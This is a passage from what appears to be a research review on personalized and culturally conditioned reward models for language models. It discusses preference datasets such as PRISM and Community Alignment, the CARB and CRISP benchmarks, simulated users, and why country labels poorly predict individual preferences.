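PRISM's candidate responses were sampled independently, which limits what these ratings can reveal. Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find the main ways paired responses differ, then described those differences in words. In PRISM, the responses differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For example, one reply about abortion might give facts while the other declines to discuss the subject. A rater's choice between them would reveal more about their view of refusals than their view of abortion.

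### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build a larger dataset, also called Community Alignment, with annotators in the same five countries. In total, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of which are not in English. In each comparison, the annotator picks one of four responses, which gives three pairwise preferences. All four responses are written to contrast, except in the first turn of a conversation, when one is Llama's ordinary answer.

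The typical annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, while the typical PRISM participant completed 6 and 19. The additional choices provide more evidence about each person's tastes. Some of the methods in the previous section require people to choose repeatedly between the same responses, but few did.

At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so developers can estimate how opinion splits on a particular set of responses. Calibrating a set of reward functions requires such estimates. PRISM, by contrast, has only one annotator per prompt.

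Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues did not give their network these explanations, but used them to check the differences it had found. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the network's four main differences between the responses, compared with 33% for four picked at random from the remaining differences.

### The same people two years later

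Few public datasets follow real individuals. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports that only 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users, those in the tests described earlier, remained after researchers required at least five comparisons per person and removed unsuitable prompts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) still relies on PRISM and Community Alignment for its data on disagreement. *PEARL* (2026) describes PRISM as the only public dataset in which the same user rates several responses to one prompt on a numerical scale.

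The main addition is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which re-recruited 530 of PRISM's participants from 52 countries in 2025 and collected 8,473 conversations and more than 67,000 judgments. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behavior they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging for training on old choices, although it is easier to keep agreeing with a general statement such as "be honest" than with a choice between two particular replies.

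Participants compared four models without knowing which was which. The pooled model was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the personalized model also learned a vector for each user. People picked the personalized model's first answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%, compared with 22.0% for an ordinary Llama model and 17.7% for one with a description of the user in its prompt. Most of the gain came from training on a diverse group, and knowing the individual added little. PRISM's candidate responses may partly explain this, since a user vector can only learn preferences about differences that those responses contained.

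### What better data cost

Recruiting a broad range of people is difficult even with good pay. Annotators for Community Alignment earned $28 to $90 an hour, but they all needed some English because the instructions were in English and staff had to check their written reasons for their choices. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Half of the French annotators had at least some graduate education. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. According to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), PRISM has a similar bias, and more than 40% of its participants came from the United States or Britain.

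Quality checks can make this worse if they remove unusual opinions along with careless answers. Community Alignment's attention tests avoid this problem because failing them indicates carelessness, whatever a person's values. In one test, the user asks for a science essay, and only one candidate response is an essay. The others include a recipe and a joke.

Translation allows people in different countries to judge the same prompts, but the shared prompts were all first written in English. The researchers dropped a few that made no sense elsewhere, such as one about the SAT, a US college admissions test. Letting people write their own prompts captures what they actually ask, but then annotators no longer judge the same prompts. Because some models' responses reflect different values in Hindi and English, people writing in different languages may also be choosing among different kinds of responses.

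Privacy is harder to protect as the data become more useful. A record that links someone's age, country and religion to dozens of conversations about family and politics could identify that person even without a name. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, screened for personal details and forbade users of the data to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that a risk remains. People seem more comfortable when they supply the information knowingly. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of personalization at 74 out of 100 on average when it used explicit ratings or stated preferences, and 53 when it inferred preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

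A drawback of contrasting candidates is that they can be unlike anything a chatbot would normally write. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, after accounting for length. The annotators may care little about the environment, or they may just as well have wanted a simple travel tip and disliked a reply in which the model, instructed to be diverse, put a value first.

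A single reward model ranks responses by Borda count, so adding many traditional responses can also change the order of the others. Developers who train a single reward model on such data should correct for this. A conditioned reward model can benefit more from the contrasts between responses because it can attribute different choices to different people.

The new method will still miss some responses. Four in ten of its sets had no traditional response, and it can only cover values that the language model generates. Letting annotators write the reply they wanted, as the pilot did, is slower but avoids this limit.

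### Simulated users

Simulated users avoid recruitment and most of the privacy risk, and *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites privacy and cost as reasons researchers use them. Some are purely mathematical. PersonalLLM, one of the benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), creates each user by giving different weights to ten existing reward models. Each user's preferences are therefore a mixture of those models' preferences, so the method cannot reveal a preference that none of the ten captures.

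Other simulations ask a language model to play a person. PRISM-X offers an unusually direct test because GPT-4o played the people who took part in the real experiment, using their backgrounds, values and stated wishes. The simulated rankings matched the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.98, but they were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favorite model 40% of the time when given that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

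The simulated users also preferred general policy debates, such as universal basic income, and avoided abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, which real participants raised. They resembled one another far more than real people did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which would include the grieving user's. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best 45% of the time and the model listed last as best only 7% of the time, though the order was random.

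GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers gave it only a simple profile, so newer simulators may do better. A more detailed profile alone is not enough. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that personas with detailed demographics and personalities produced nearly the same preferences as personas with no features. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) cites evidence that simulated personas stereotype the groups they represent, and warns that these personas can create an illusion of human involvement.

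Agarwal and colleagues simulated choices from the survey answers of 2,000 real people in 20 countries. Language models turned each person's answers into realistic requests, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that conflicts with them, producing about 500,000 comparisons. In a check on five countries, a simple classifier identified a person's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons, so the comparisons preserved much of the difference between countries.

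However, the survey respondents never saw these responses, and the values people state in a survey may not predict which chatbot responses they prefer. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey, but they barely did so when Zhang and colleagues asked people to choose between replies to everyday prompts. Someone may tell a survey that children should learn religious faith and still not want a chatbot to mention God after a death.

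## Reward models conditioned on country or culture

Researchers often use surveys and etiquette guides to make reward models "culturally aware", because these sources cover many more countries than datasets of people's choices between chatbot responses do. The phrase can refer to three abilities. A reward model might encode facts and customs, for example that restaurant customers in Japan don't usually tip. It might identify what is appropriate in a particular setting, such as how a guest should thank the host of a dinner in Japan. Or it might predict which responses people in Japan prefer.

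A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could describe every custom in a guidebook and still fail to predict whether Japanese users prefer long or short answers, or whether a user who knows a custom wants help breaking it.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models to predict preferences. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method called Think-as-Locals and a benchmark called CARB, which covers several abilities. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to judge appropriate behavior.

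| | Ability | Source of the "right" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization | Predicting preferences | Ratings by people in each country |
| CARB, knowledge and language | Knowing facts, customs and idioms | Reference texts |
| CARB, values | Predicting a country's survey answer | World Values Survey |
| CARB, safety | Judging what is appropriate | Responses by language models to toxic prompts |
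| CRISP | Judging what is appropriate | Written norms, applied by a language model |

Only the first row tests a reward model against people's own judgments of chatbot responses.

### Choices by people in seven countries

Oh and colleagues start with a global reward model trained on broad preference data, then train a separate copy for each of seven countries (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada). The data are English-language ratings from PRISM, which they convert into pairwise comparisons. They leave out the United States and Britain, whose opinions they treat as the majority view.

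The method, Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization, filters the comparisons and then weights them. Let p be the probability of choosing the participant's preferred response, calculated from the global model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. The filter keeps a comparison only if p is below a threshold τ. At τ = 0.5, it keeps only comparisons in which the global model favors the response that the participant rejected. The best threshold was 0.7, which also keeps comparisons in which the global model only weakly favors the response that the participant preferred. About 58% of the comparisons remain.

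Each remaining comparison gets the weight

W = min(e^([r_g(x, y₊) − r_g(x, y₋)]/β), 1),

which multiplies its usual training loss. For example, a Canadian participant asked whether Nietzsche was wrong and preferred a reply that declined to judge. The global model scored that reply −0.89 and the other one 0.51. With β = 1, the weight is e^(−1.4), or about 0.25, so this choice counts a quarter as much as one with which the global model agrees. (One sentence in the paper defines strong disagreement the other way round, but the equations and examples give it the lower weight.)

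The reasoning is that a mild disagreement may reflect a subtle cultural difference, while a strong one is more likely to be an error or an extreme opinion. People with unusual values could dispute that assumption. The global model can also be wrong. Another Canadian asked about being too old to learn Japanese and preferred an encouraging reply. The global model scored that reply at −1.5 and scored the other, in which the chatbot wrote as though it were a 58-year-old learner, at 4.75. The participant's choice was sensible and had nothing obvious to do with Canada, but its weight would be only about 0.002.

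The table shows average accuracy over the seven countries, using a small global model from the OpenAssistant project.

| | All choices | Choices where the participant and the global model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Ordinary training on the country's choices | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights, initial settings | 62.7% | 40.6% |
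| Filter and weights, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The global model scores 0% in the last column by definition. A model that always contradicted it would score 100% there but only about 41% on all choices. Training with the filter alone moved the model in that direction. It got 63% of the disagreements right, but the figures imply that it got only about 36% right when the participant and the global model agreed. Oh and colleagues therefore treat a high score on disagreements as a possible sign of a skewed model, and look for a balance between the two columns.

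The tuned model still predicts the global model's choice in more than 70% of disagreements. With the initial settings, the method predicted correctly in many more of these cases and lost less than one point of overall accuracy, so those settings might suit a developer who cares most about the differences.

The tuned method beat ordinary training in five of the seven countries, by up to 2.5 points, and did slightly worse in Chile and New Zealand. In a separate test, filtering comparisons with the global model gave 63.7%, compared with 60.3% when the same number were kept at random. But the tuned settings were the ones that scored highest on these test choices, which probably inflates the result a little.

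These results are based on a small number of real people. The test set contains 15% of each country's participants, and a country needed just over 20 participants to qualify, so some figures may depend on three or four people. The reported margins of error cover only differences between training runs.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is specific to a country. With a larger global model, Tülu 3, accuracy was 62.6% before training, 62.9% after ordinary training and 63.0% with the weights alone. Adding the filter lowered it to 61.8%, even with tuned settings. The weaker OpenAssistant model may therefore have gained mainly by learning what makes any response good, rather than what people in a particular country prefer. Training on Canadians' choices and predicting Chileans' would help separate these explanations, but Oh and colleagues report no such test.

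They also compared the models' scores for survey answers with the proportion of people in each country who gave each answer. On a scale where 100 means the two distributions are identical, average similarity rose from 83.0 for the global model to 89.7, although Australia's score fell slightly. The average covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which they selected because the method had predicted choices best there.

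### Reference answers for ten cultures

CARB contains 8,576 test sets, each with a prompt, one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. It identifies its ten cultures by language; for example, "English" covers the United States and Britain, and "Arabic" covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan.

For customs, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions based on statements from sources such as the *Cultural Atlas*, an online guide. Strong language models wrote the correct responses using the relevant reference text. To get plausible wrong responses, the researchers gave models a text about a different culture. In one Chinese item, the task is to identify true statements about etiquette. The correct response, based on a sentence in the *Cultural Atlas*, is that tipping is demeaning because it is something a superior does to an inferior. Two of the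 wrong responses call tipping a sign of respect.

The language items often test idioms. In one, the model must choose among Russian translations of a sentence about being misunderstood. The correct translation uses a Russian proverb about God seeing the truth, and the others translate the sentence literally.

The safety items use prompts from datasets of toxic text. In a Spanish example, the user swears while commenting on a hacker's arrest. The correct response is a long lecture about respectful language, written by Llama 3.3, and one of the wrong responses swears along with the user. The item distinguishes a polite response from a rude one, but it isn't evidence that people in Spain want the lecture.

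Three students checked samples of these responses after reading the reference material. They agreed on 72% of judgments about whether the correct responses were culturally appropriate, and on 81% of judgments about whether the wrong ones were factually incorrect. Their review tests whether the responses match the references, but not whether the references describe people accurately.

Qwen3-235B, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, had the highest average accuracy of the reward models tested, at 76.5%. The best model that outputs a single score, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 73.0%. Qwen3-235B may have had an advantage because it also wrote some of the responses in the benchmark. Accuracy varied by language, and the top score was 85.3% in German but 70.4% in Arabic.

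Values were the hardest domain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to values being nuanced and subjective, but the way the items were made suggests a more specific reason. In one item, the model must play a Japanese person and rate from 1 to 10 how far they agree that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The survey value for Japan, based on 1,353 people, is 8, so the correct response expresses strong agreement. The three wrong responses reject the claim, and one mentions a grandmother who made everything by hand and lived to 98.

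Nothing in that response is false, and a real Japanese person could have written it. A reward model can't find the right answer by detecting mistakes or bad writing, so it has to estimate how the country answered. Success shows that the model can predict a national survey result, but not that it can predict what a particular Japanese user thinks or which chatbot response that user would prefer.

### Do CARB scores predict later behavior?

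A benchmark for reward models is more useful if high-scoring reward models produce better language models. To test this for CARB, Zhang and colleagues had four language models write 16 answers to each question and used 20 reward models to pick the best answer. They then compared the reward models' ranking on CARB with the quality of the answers each one picked. Across the four language models and three cultural tests, the rank correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.83. For M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.41.

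A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama-based language model separately with each of 17 reward models. One of the tests afterward was BLEnD, which covers everyday knowledge in different cultures. Based on the scores in the paper, the reward models' CARB scores account for about 68% of the variation in BLEnD results, and their M-RewardBench scores for only 2%.

Much of this contrast depends on one reward model, which the paper reports as scoring 31% on M-RewardBench, worse than guessing. Without that model, M-RewardBench would account for about 35% of the variation, still well below CARB's share. GPT-4o rated the BLEnD answers against reference answers, so the experiment shows that CARB helps predict cultural knowledge. It did not test whether people in these countries would like the trained models better.

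### When the score follows the language or the label

A reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reason, for instance by favoring any response that names the country in the question. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 300 knowledge items in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They made four kinds of change to the correct responses:

- reversing the central idea, for example from "the Chinese value collectivism" to "the Chinese value individualism"
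- removing the name of the culture, so that "the Chinese" becomes "people"
- translating the response into another language
- rewording it without changing its meaning

The score should change most when the central idea is reversed. This was true of only the best of the five single-score models tested and the best two of the five language models used as judges. The other models' scores changed more with surface features, so a false statement in the right language could score highly. A language model trained on such scores could learn to mention the user's country often without learning anything about it.

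Some of these score changes are reasonable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing a culture's name can make a response less clear, and that reward models are usually trained on responses in the same language as the prompt. A user who asks a question in Chinese usually has good reason to dislike an answer in Spanish. Rewording, which is the purest test of a surface change, affected scores least.

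The effect of language also depends on a model's strongest language. When the researchers scored translations of the same response, a reward model built on Qwen was most consistent with Chinese prompts, while two built on Llama and Gemma favored English. They suspect the difference comes from the text used to train the underlying models.

### Writing the criteria first

Think-as-Locals tries to make a reward model judge the content of two responses by having it write down criteria before comparing them. The reward model, a language model, lists what someone from the relevant culture might care about, weights each criterion, evaluates both responses and chooses one.

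It is trained with reinforcement learning, using a two-part reward. The first part is +1 if the model picks the correct response and −1 if it doesn't. The second measures how much the model's probability for the correct verdict rises after it writes its criteria, so criteria that favor the wrong response reduce the reward.

In one example, the question is which observation about Chinese etiquette is most accurate. One response says that guests usually arrive on time at someone's home, and the other says they usually arrive a little late. The original Qwen2.5-7B model preferred the second. After training, it gave accuracy 60% of the weight, relevance 30% and completeness 10%, and chose the first, which is the reference answer. None of these criteria is specific to China, so the improvement here came from knowing the custom or giving facts more weight rather than from reasoning like a local.

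The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Think-as-Locals, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Think-as-Locals, Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Think-as-Locals, Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% | 84.3% |
| RM-R1 (7B), an earlier reasoning method, retrained on the same data | 54.6% | 75.5% |

The much smaller models overtook Qwen3-235B, which got 76.0% on the same items. But the RM-R1 result suggests that most of the gain came from the data and only about three points from the new method. About 45% of the training examples were samples that Zhang and colleagues had set aside while building CARB. Those examples would teach a model the customs, but also how CARB constructs right and wrong answers. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, which does not share that construction, rose less, by 3.3 points for the 7B model.

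The training data also included nearly 12,000 examples from CARE, in which native annotators rated responses to questions about their own culture. These human ratings were used only for training, but the CARB scores measure agreement with reference texts and survey values.

Training reduced the reliance on surface cues. When the researchers repeated their four changes, reversing the central idea had more influence on the trained model than on the original, and the surface changes had less influence. The written criteria strengthened this effect.

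### From a norm to a preference

CARB's questions are often directly about a custom. Yuan and colleagues want a reward model to recognize when a custom matters even though nobody mentions it. They collected 1,636 norms from three existing datasets and used GPT-5.5 to place each one in up to three social settings. GPT-5.5 then wrote a scenario that requires a practical decision, without stating the norm.

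Other copies of GPT-5.5 checked the scenarios. One tried to answer without seeing the norm, and another judged whether the scenario contained enough clues and whether it gave the norm away. The researchers discarded scenarios that still failed after five rounds. The final dataset has 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, and 222 of these scenarios form a test called NormCompass.

Next, ten language models answered each scenario, and other models wrote deliberately better or worse answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given the norm, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how appropriate the proposed action was. If two answers to the same scenario got different ratings, the higher-rated one became the preferred response in a pairwise comparison. Yuan and colleagues then trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry method. These reward models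 receive the name of the culture, the scenario and the answer, but not the norm.

The researchers tested the reward models on NormCompass and CultureForest, another test of norms in social situations. Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers written by the same language model.

| | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP, 0.6B | 3.87 | 58.9 |
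| CRISP, 4B | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| QRM Gemma-2, 27B | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1, 70B | 3.83 | 55.4 |

Both CRISP models beat general reward models many times their size. The NormCompass result partly reflects how well they match the judge, because GPT-5.6 Sol rated both the training and test answers. CultureForest is the stronger test because it uses a different judge. All seven general reward models did worse than chance on CultureForest, so the qualities they reward may slightly conflict with following a norm.

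In one example from a German workplace, colleagues give a departing employee a gift, and the norm is to open it right away. One answer recommends doing so, while another suggests thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. CRISP favored the first answer, while the general reward models favored the second, which is just as polite but breaks the norm. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 71 scenarios with appropriate, vague and inappropriate answers of comparable style and length. General reward models often ranked the appropriate answer above the vague one, although they were less reliable when the alternative was polite but inappropriate.

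Two human annotators rated just 100 answers with the norm in front of them, and their ratings agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's about as well as with each other's. That agreement supports using the model to apply a norm, but it doesn't show whether Germans follow the norm about gifts or would want a chatbot to recommend it. Yuan and colleagues warn that the norms may simplify varied practices, and that nobody should use the model to make assumptions about individuals.

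CRISP also worked as a reward for training language models. Training Qwen3-4B with it raised the model's score from 3.27 to 3.69 on NormCompass and from 56.2 to 57.6 on CultureForest. A general reward model of the same size raised the NormCompass score to 3.52 but lowered the CultureForest score to 24.0, and badly formatted answers explain almost none of that drop.

CRISP helped most in scenarios where the original language model had missed the relevant norm, and it made answers worse where the model had already identified the norm clearly. To counter this, Yuan and colleagues added a second reward for explanations that rely on the right norm. The second reward reduced the harm and raised Qwen3-4B's NormCompass score to 3.86, but it requires a written norm for every training scenario.

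## What a country or culture label leaves out

A reward model conditioned on country gives everyone with the same label the same scores. The case for such a model rests on four premises:

1. People who share a culture have fairly stable preferences.
2. A user's country or language identifies that culture.
3. Choices between responses, or answers to surveys, measure those preferences.
4. One score per response can express them.

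Each premise is partly true, and how far it holds depends on the topic. Knowing a user's country may be enough to explain the local tipping custom, but it gives little idea of whether a grieving user wants to hear about God.

### Stable preferences and shared preferences

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) cites research suggesting that differences between Eastern and Western societies, for example in how people resolve conflicts, have persisted through economic development and technological change. Individuals can be consistent too, as most PRISM participants were when researchers contacted them again two years later.

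Anthropologists object to treating a culture as a fixed list of traits. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that people dispute their norms, adapt them to the occasion and change them over time, so disagreement is part of a culture and not an error in measuring it. The paper examines 20 handpicked benchmarks and faults six for assuming that people in a culture agree. One of the six, *Social Chemistry 101*, collected explanations that showed people reasoning in different ways, but still trained models on the most common answers.

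Preferences within a country may be stable without being shared. A country could split 60 to 40 over religious condolences for decades, and a reward model could represent that split, with its developers collecting new data as opinion moved. This argument for culture-conditioned rewards is easier to defend than one that assumes shared preferences, but it supports less. A stable split does not show which reply a particular person wants, and a national average can stay level while young and old people move in opposite directions.

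### The nation as a stand-in for culture

A country label is often available when nothing else is known about the user. It is also informative, because people in a country share laws, public holidays and usually a school system. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that nationality is useful as one layer among many. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reaches a similar conclusion from more than 50 papers, and describes countries, languages and surveys as giving a partial view of culture.

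Problems arise when developers treat a country or culture label as a full description of the people it covers. Nations are political creations that contain many religions, languages and classes, and cultures cross national borders. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize one benchmark, SeaExam, for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another, LLM-GLOBE, for treating Arabic as the marker of one "Middle Eastern culture".

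Migration makes the choice of label harder. Suppose the grieving user was born in India, lives in Toronto, writes in English and belongs to a Christian church. A model given "India" might offer Hindu condolences, and one given "Canada" might offer secular ones. A model given only the language could infer almost anything. None of these labels identifies the user's faith, and the most useful label depends on the question. Canadian rules apply to registering the death, while the customs of the church matter more for planning the funeral.

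Developers could add religion, age and migration history to the label, but the groups would shrink quickly. Fifty countries, five religions, four age groups and two migration statuses make 2,000 combinations. With PRISM's 1,500 participants, there would be less than one person per combination on average.

### From a national average to a person

Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another prefer the religious reply to the grieving user, and each country supplies half the users. A survey of 200 people in each country would almost certainly detect the difference. Yet someone who guessed each user's preference from the country label would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% without it. The difference between the countries accounts for only 4% of the variation in preferences, and the other 96% is among people in the same country.

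Reinforcement learning can turn this modest difference into a stereotype. If people always choose the reply they prefer and β is 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply learns to give each country's majority reply about 98% of the time. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices would score the replies equally, and the model would give each reply half the time.

The label therefore raises the share of users who get the reply they prefer from 50% to about 60%, but only the majorities benefit. The 40% of people in each country who differ from the majority got their preferred reply half the time under the single reward and now get it less than 2% of the time.

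A single past choice can predict a person's preference better than the label does. Suppose everyone picks the kind of reply they prefer 80% of the time. One earlier choice then identifies a person's preference correctly in 80% of cases. Adding the country changes how confident the guess should be, but not the guess. Even in the more religious country, someone who picked a secular reply before has a 73% chance of preferring secular replies.

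The ecological fallacy is inferring an individual's behavior from a group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) looked for its effects in models that predict how individual annotators judge toxic text. Adding network layers for demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions.

Labels are much more useful when groups differ sharply. If 95% of people in one country and 5% in the other preferred a given response, guessing each person's preference from their country would be right 95% of the time.

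### Demographic labels against individual information

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different kinds of information about a person help to predict that person's ratings. They trained a language model on half of the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The model received no information about the rater, demographic data, some of the rater's earlier ratings, or a "value profile", which is a written list of values that another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, inferred from the earlier ratings. The table shows the percentage of ratings predicted correctly.

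| Information about the rater | Toxicity of chatbot conversations (DICES) | Hate speech | US political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 70.5 | 52.0 |
| All demographic data | 71.6 | 70.7 | 61.0 |
| Value profile | 75.7 | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Up to 16 (DICES) or 32 earlier ratings | 77.0 | 76.3 | 62.3 |

Knowing only a rater's country left accuracy on DICES unchanged at 71.6%. Two earlier ratings raised it to 74.1%.

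Political opinions are the exception, but most of the demographic gain on them came from political ideology. Ideology alone reached 59.2%, while the rater's region of the United States reached 51.9%. Ideology is closer to a summary of someone's opinions than to a fact about their background, so it is unsurprising that it predicts their other political opinions.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into groups by the value profile that best predicted their ratings. On DICES, using just two groups gave 75.6% accuracy. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other a strong reaction to hate speech and sensitivity to potential harm. With four groups, the demographic mix was similar in each. On political opinions, the method largely separated liberals from conservatives without being given anyone's ideology. Groups can therefore be useful without matching demographic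 categories.

Most of these data are ratings of texts or opinions, not choices between chatbot responses. The study did include PRISM, but with too few ratings to compare the methods reliably.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, explain why demographic data can look more useful than they are. They combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, on tasks such as judging how polite an email is, and trained Llama 3 with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use. When the test included people from the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved predictions. Adding a unique ID for each person instead improved them much more, and using both was no better than using the ID alone. For people who were not in the training data, demographic data made almost no difference.

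The improvement came mainly from people with a unique combination of attributes. In the data on offensive comments, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. Because that description fits only him, the model can use it to memorize his habits without learning much about other Asian men his age. More detailed labels could also make a reward model trained on country labels appear to understand a culture when it has only memorized individuals, so developers should test it on people outside its training data.

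These annotators were all in the United States, so the results do not rule out larger differences between countries. But the Community Alignment survey also found that most of the variation was within countries, at least on its everyday prompts.

A label can even make a model's predictions about a group less accurate. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 language models as judges on three of the same tasks and compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the spread among real annotators in each group. With no label, the models matched white and college-educated annotators best. Telling a model to judge as a member of a group tended to move its predictions toward the ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, where combining two attributes made it worse.

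The asymmetry appeared only after the models were tuned to follow instructions. The researchers only prompted these models, so a reward model trained on a group's own ratings might avoid the problem. Developers who just write the user's background into a judge's instructions may encounter it.

### Do surveys and choices measure the right thing?

Developers can check a model against national surveys, in which large samples of people answer the same questions. Luther and Brown used Hofstede's survey, which scores countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They asked eight language models to answer it, first with no country named and then as people from each of six countries. Naming a country moved seven of the eight models closer to the real national scores overall.

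The overall result can hide poor results for individual countries. When the eight models were told to answer as French people, their total distance from France's scores rose from 1,310 to 1,489, while their total distance from the US scores fell from 1,028 to 909. All eight, including one from the French company Mistral, ended up closer to the US scores than to France's.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind such evaluations. The first is that answers stay the same when only the format changes. The researchers gave five language models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data, so an effect of format could be mistaken for a cultural difference.

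They then asked whether countries that are similar on some issues are also similar on others. They grouped 65 countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and again using only some of them. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, and agreement became high only when most dimensions were included. This held for both real national scores and language models' answers. Hofstede intended the dimensions to measure different things, so some mismatch is expected. Even so, two countries that agree about authority may disagree about leisure, and a reward model trained on one topic may fail on another.

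Finally, they told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. Automatically optimizing the prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because averaging many people's answers cancels out individual extremes. A real French person's answers might also be far from every national average, including France's.

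The choice of answer options can also create a preference. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking when the model had to favor one country. When they added a neutral option, the model chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. Pairwise comparisons without a tie option also risk creating preferences when people answer them.

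Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may hold in narrower cases, and they do not conclude that cultural evaluation is impossible. The models they tested are also old now. Their experiments had language models answer questions, so the results are stronger evidence against evaluations than against reward models trained on people's choices. Those reward models need their own version of the tests, with reordered responses, unfamiliar topics and new people from the same country.

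A review by Bagheri Nezhad describes work in which open-ended questions led to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, because a model could give partial or alternative answers that the fixed options left out. But better survey questions would not fix every problem. The review also cites a survey of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories.

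### Separating language from country

Many evaluations use a prompt's language to stand for a culture, as CARB does. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of stating the user's country. Three language models gave advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts were in English or a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two other language models rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

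Nigeria is a simple test of the country label because its prompts were always in English. Adding the label lowered the average rating from 4.17 to 3.77. The label also lowered the rating for Mexico with Spanish prompts, from 4.05 to 3.52, but raised it for Brazil with Portuguese prompts, from 4.10 to 4.27, so naming a country did not always make the advice more collectivist.

Jeripity Venkata measured the effect of language by comparing local-language and English prompts that named the same country. Using the local language lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings by 0.14 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's rose by 0.09, which could easily be chance. Even the Claude and Gemini effects are borderline once we allow for three comparisons. Averaging over the models would have hidden these two effects because they go in opposite directions.

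These results do not show which answer users would have preferred. Machine translation may also have changed the meaning of some prompts, and ten dilemmas are a small sample.

The audit's comparison with the World Values Survey is less reliable. It reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on average, and less individualist only in Japan. But the paper puts Japan at exactly 5 on attitudes to divorce, which under its stated formula would require every Japanese respondent to have given the most extreme answer. This problem does not affect the comparison between languages, which does not use the survey values.

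### What an act means to the people involved

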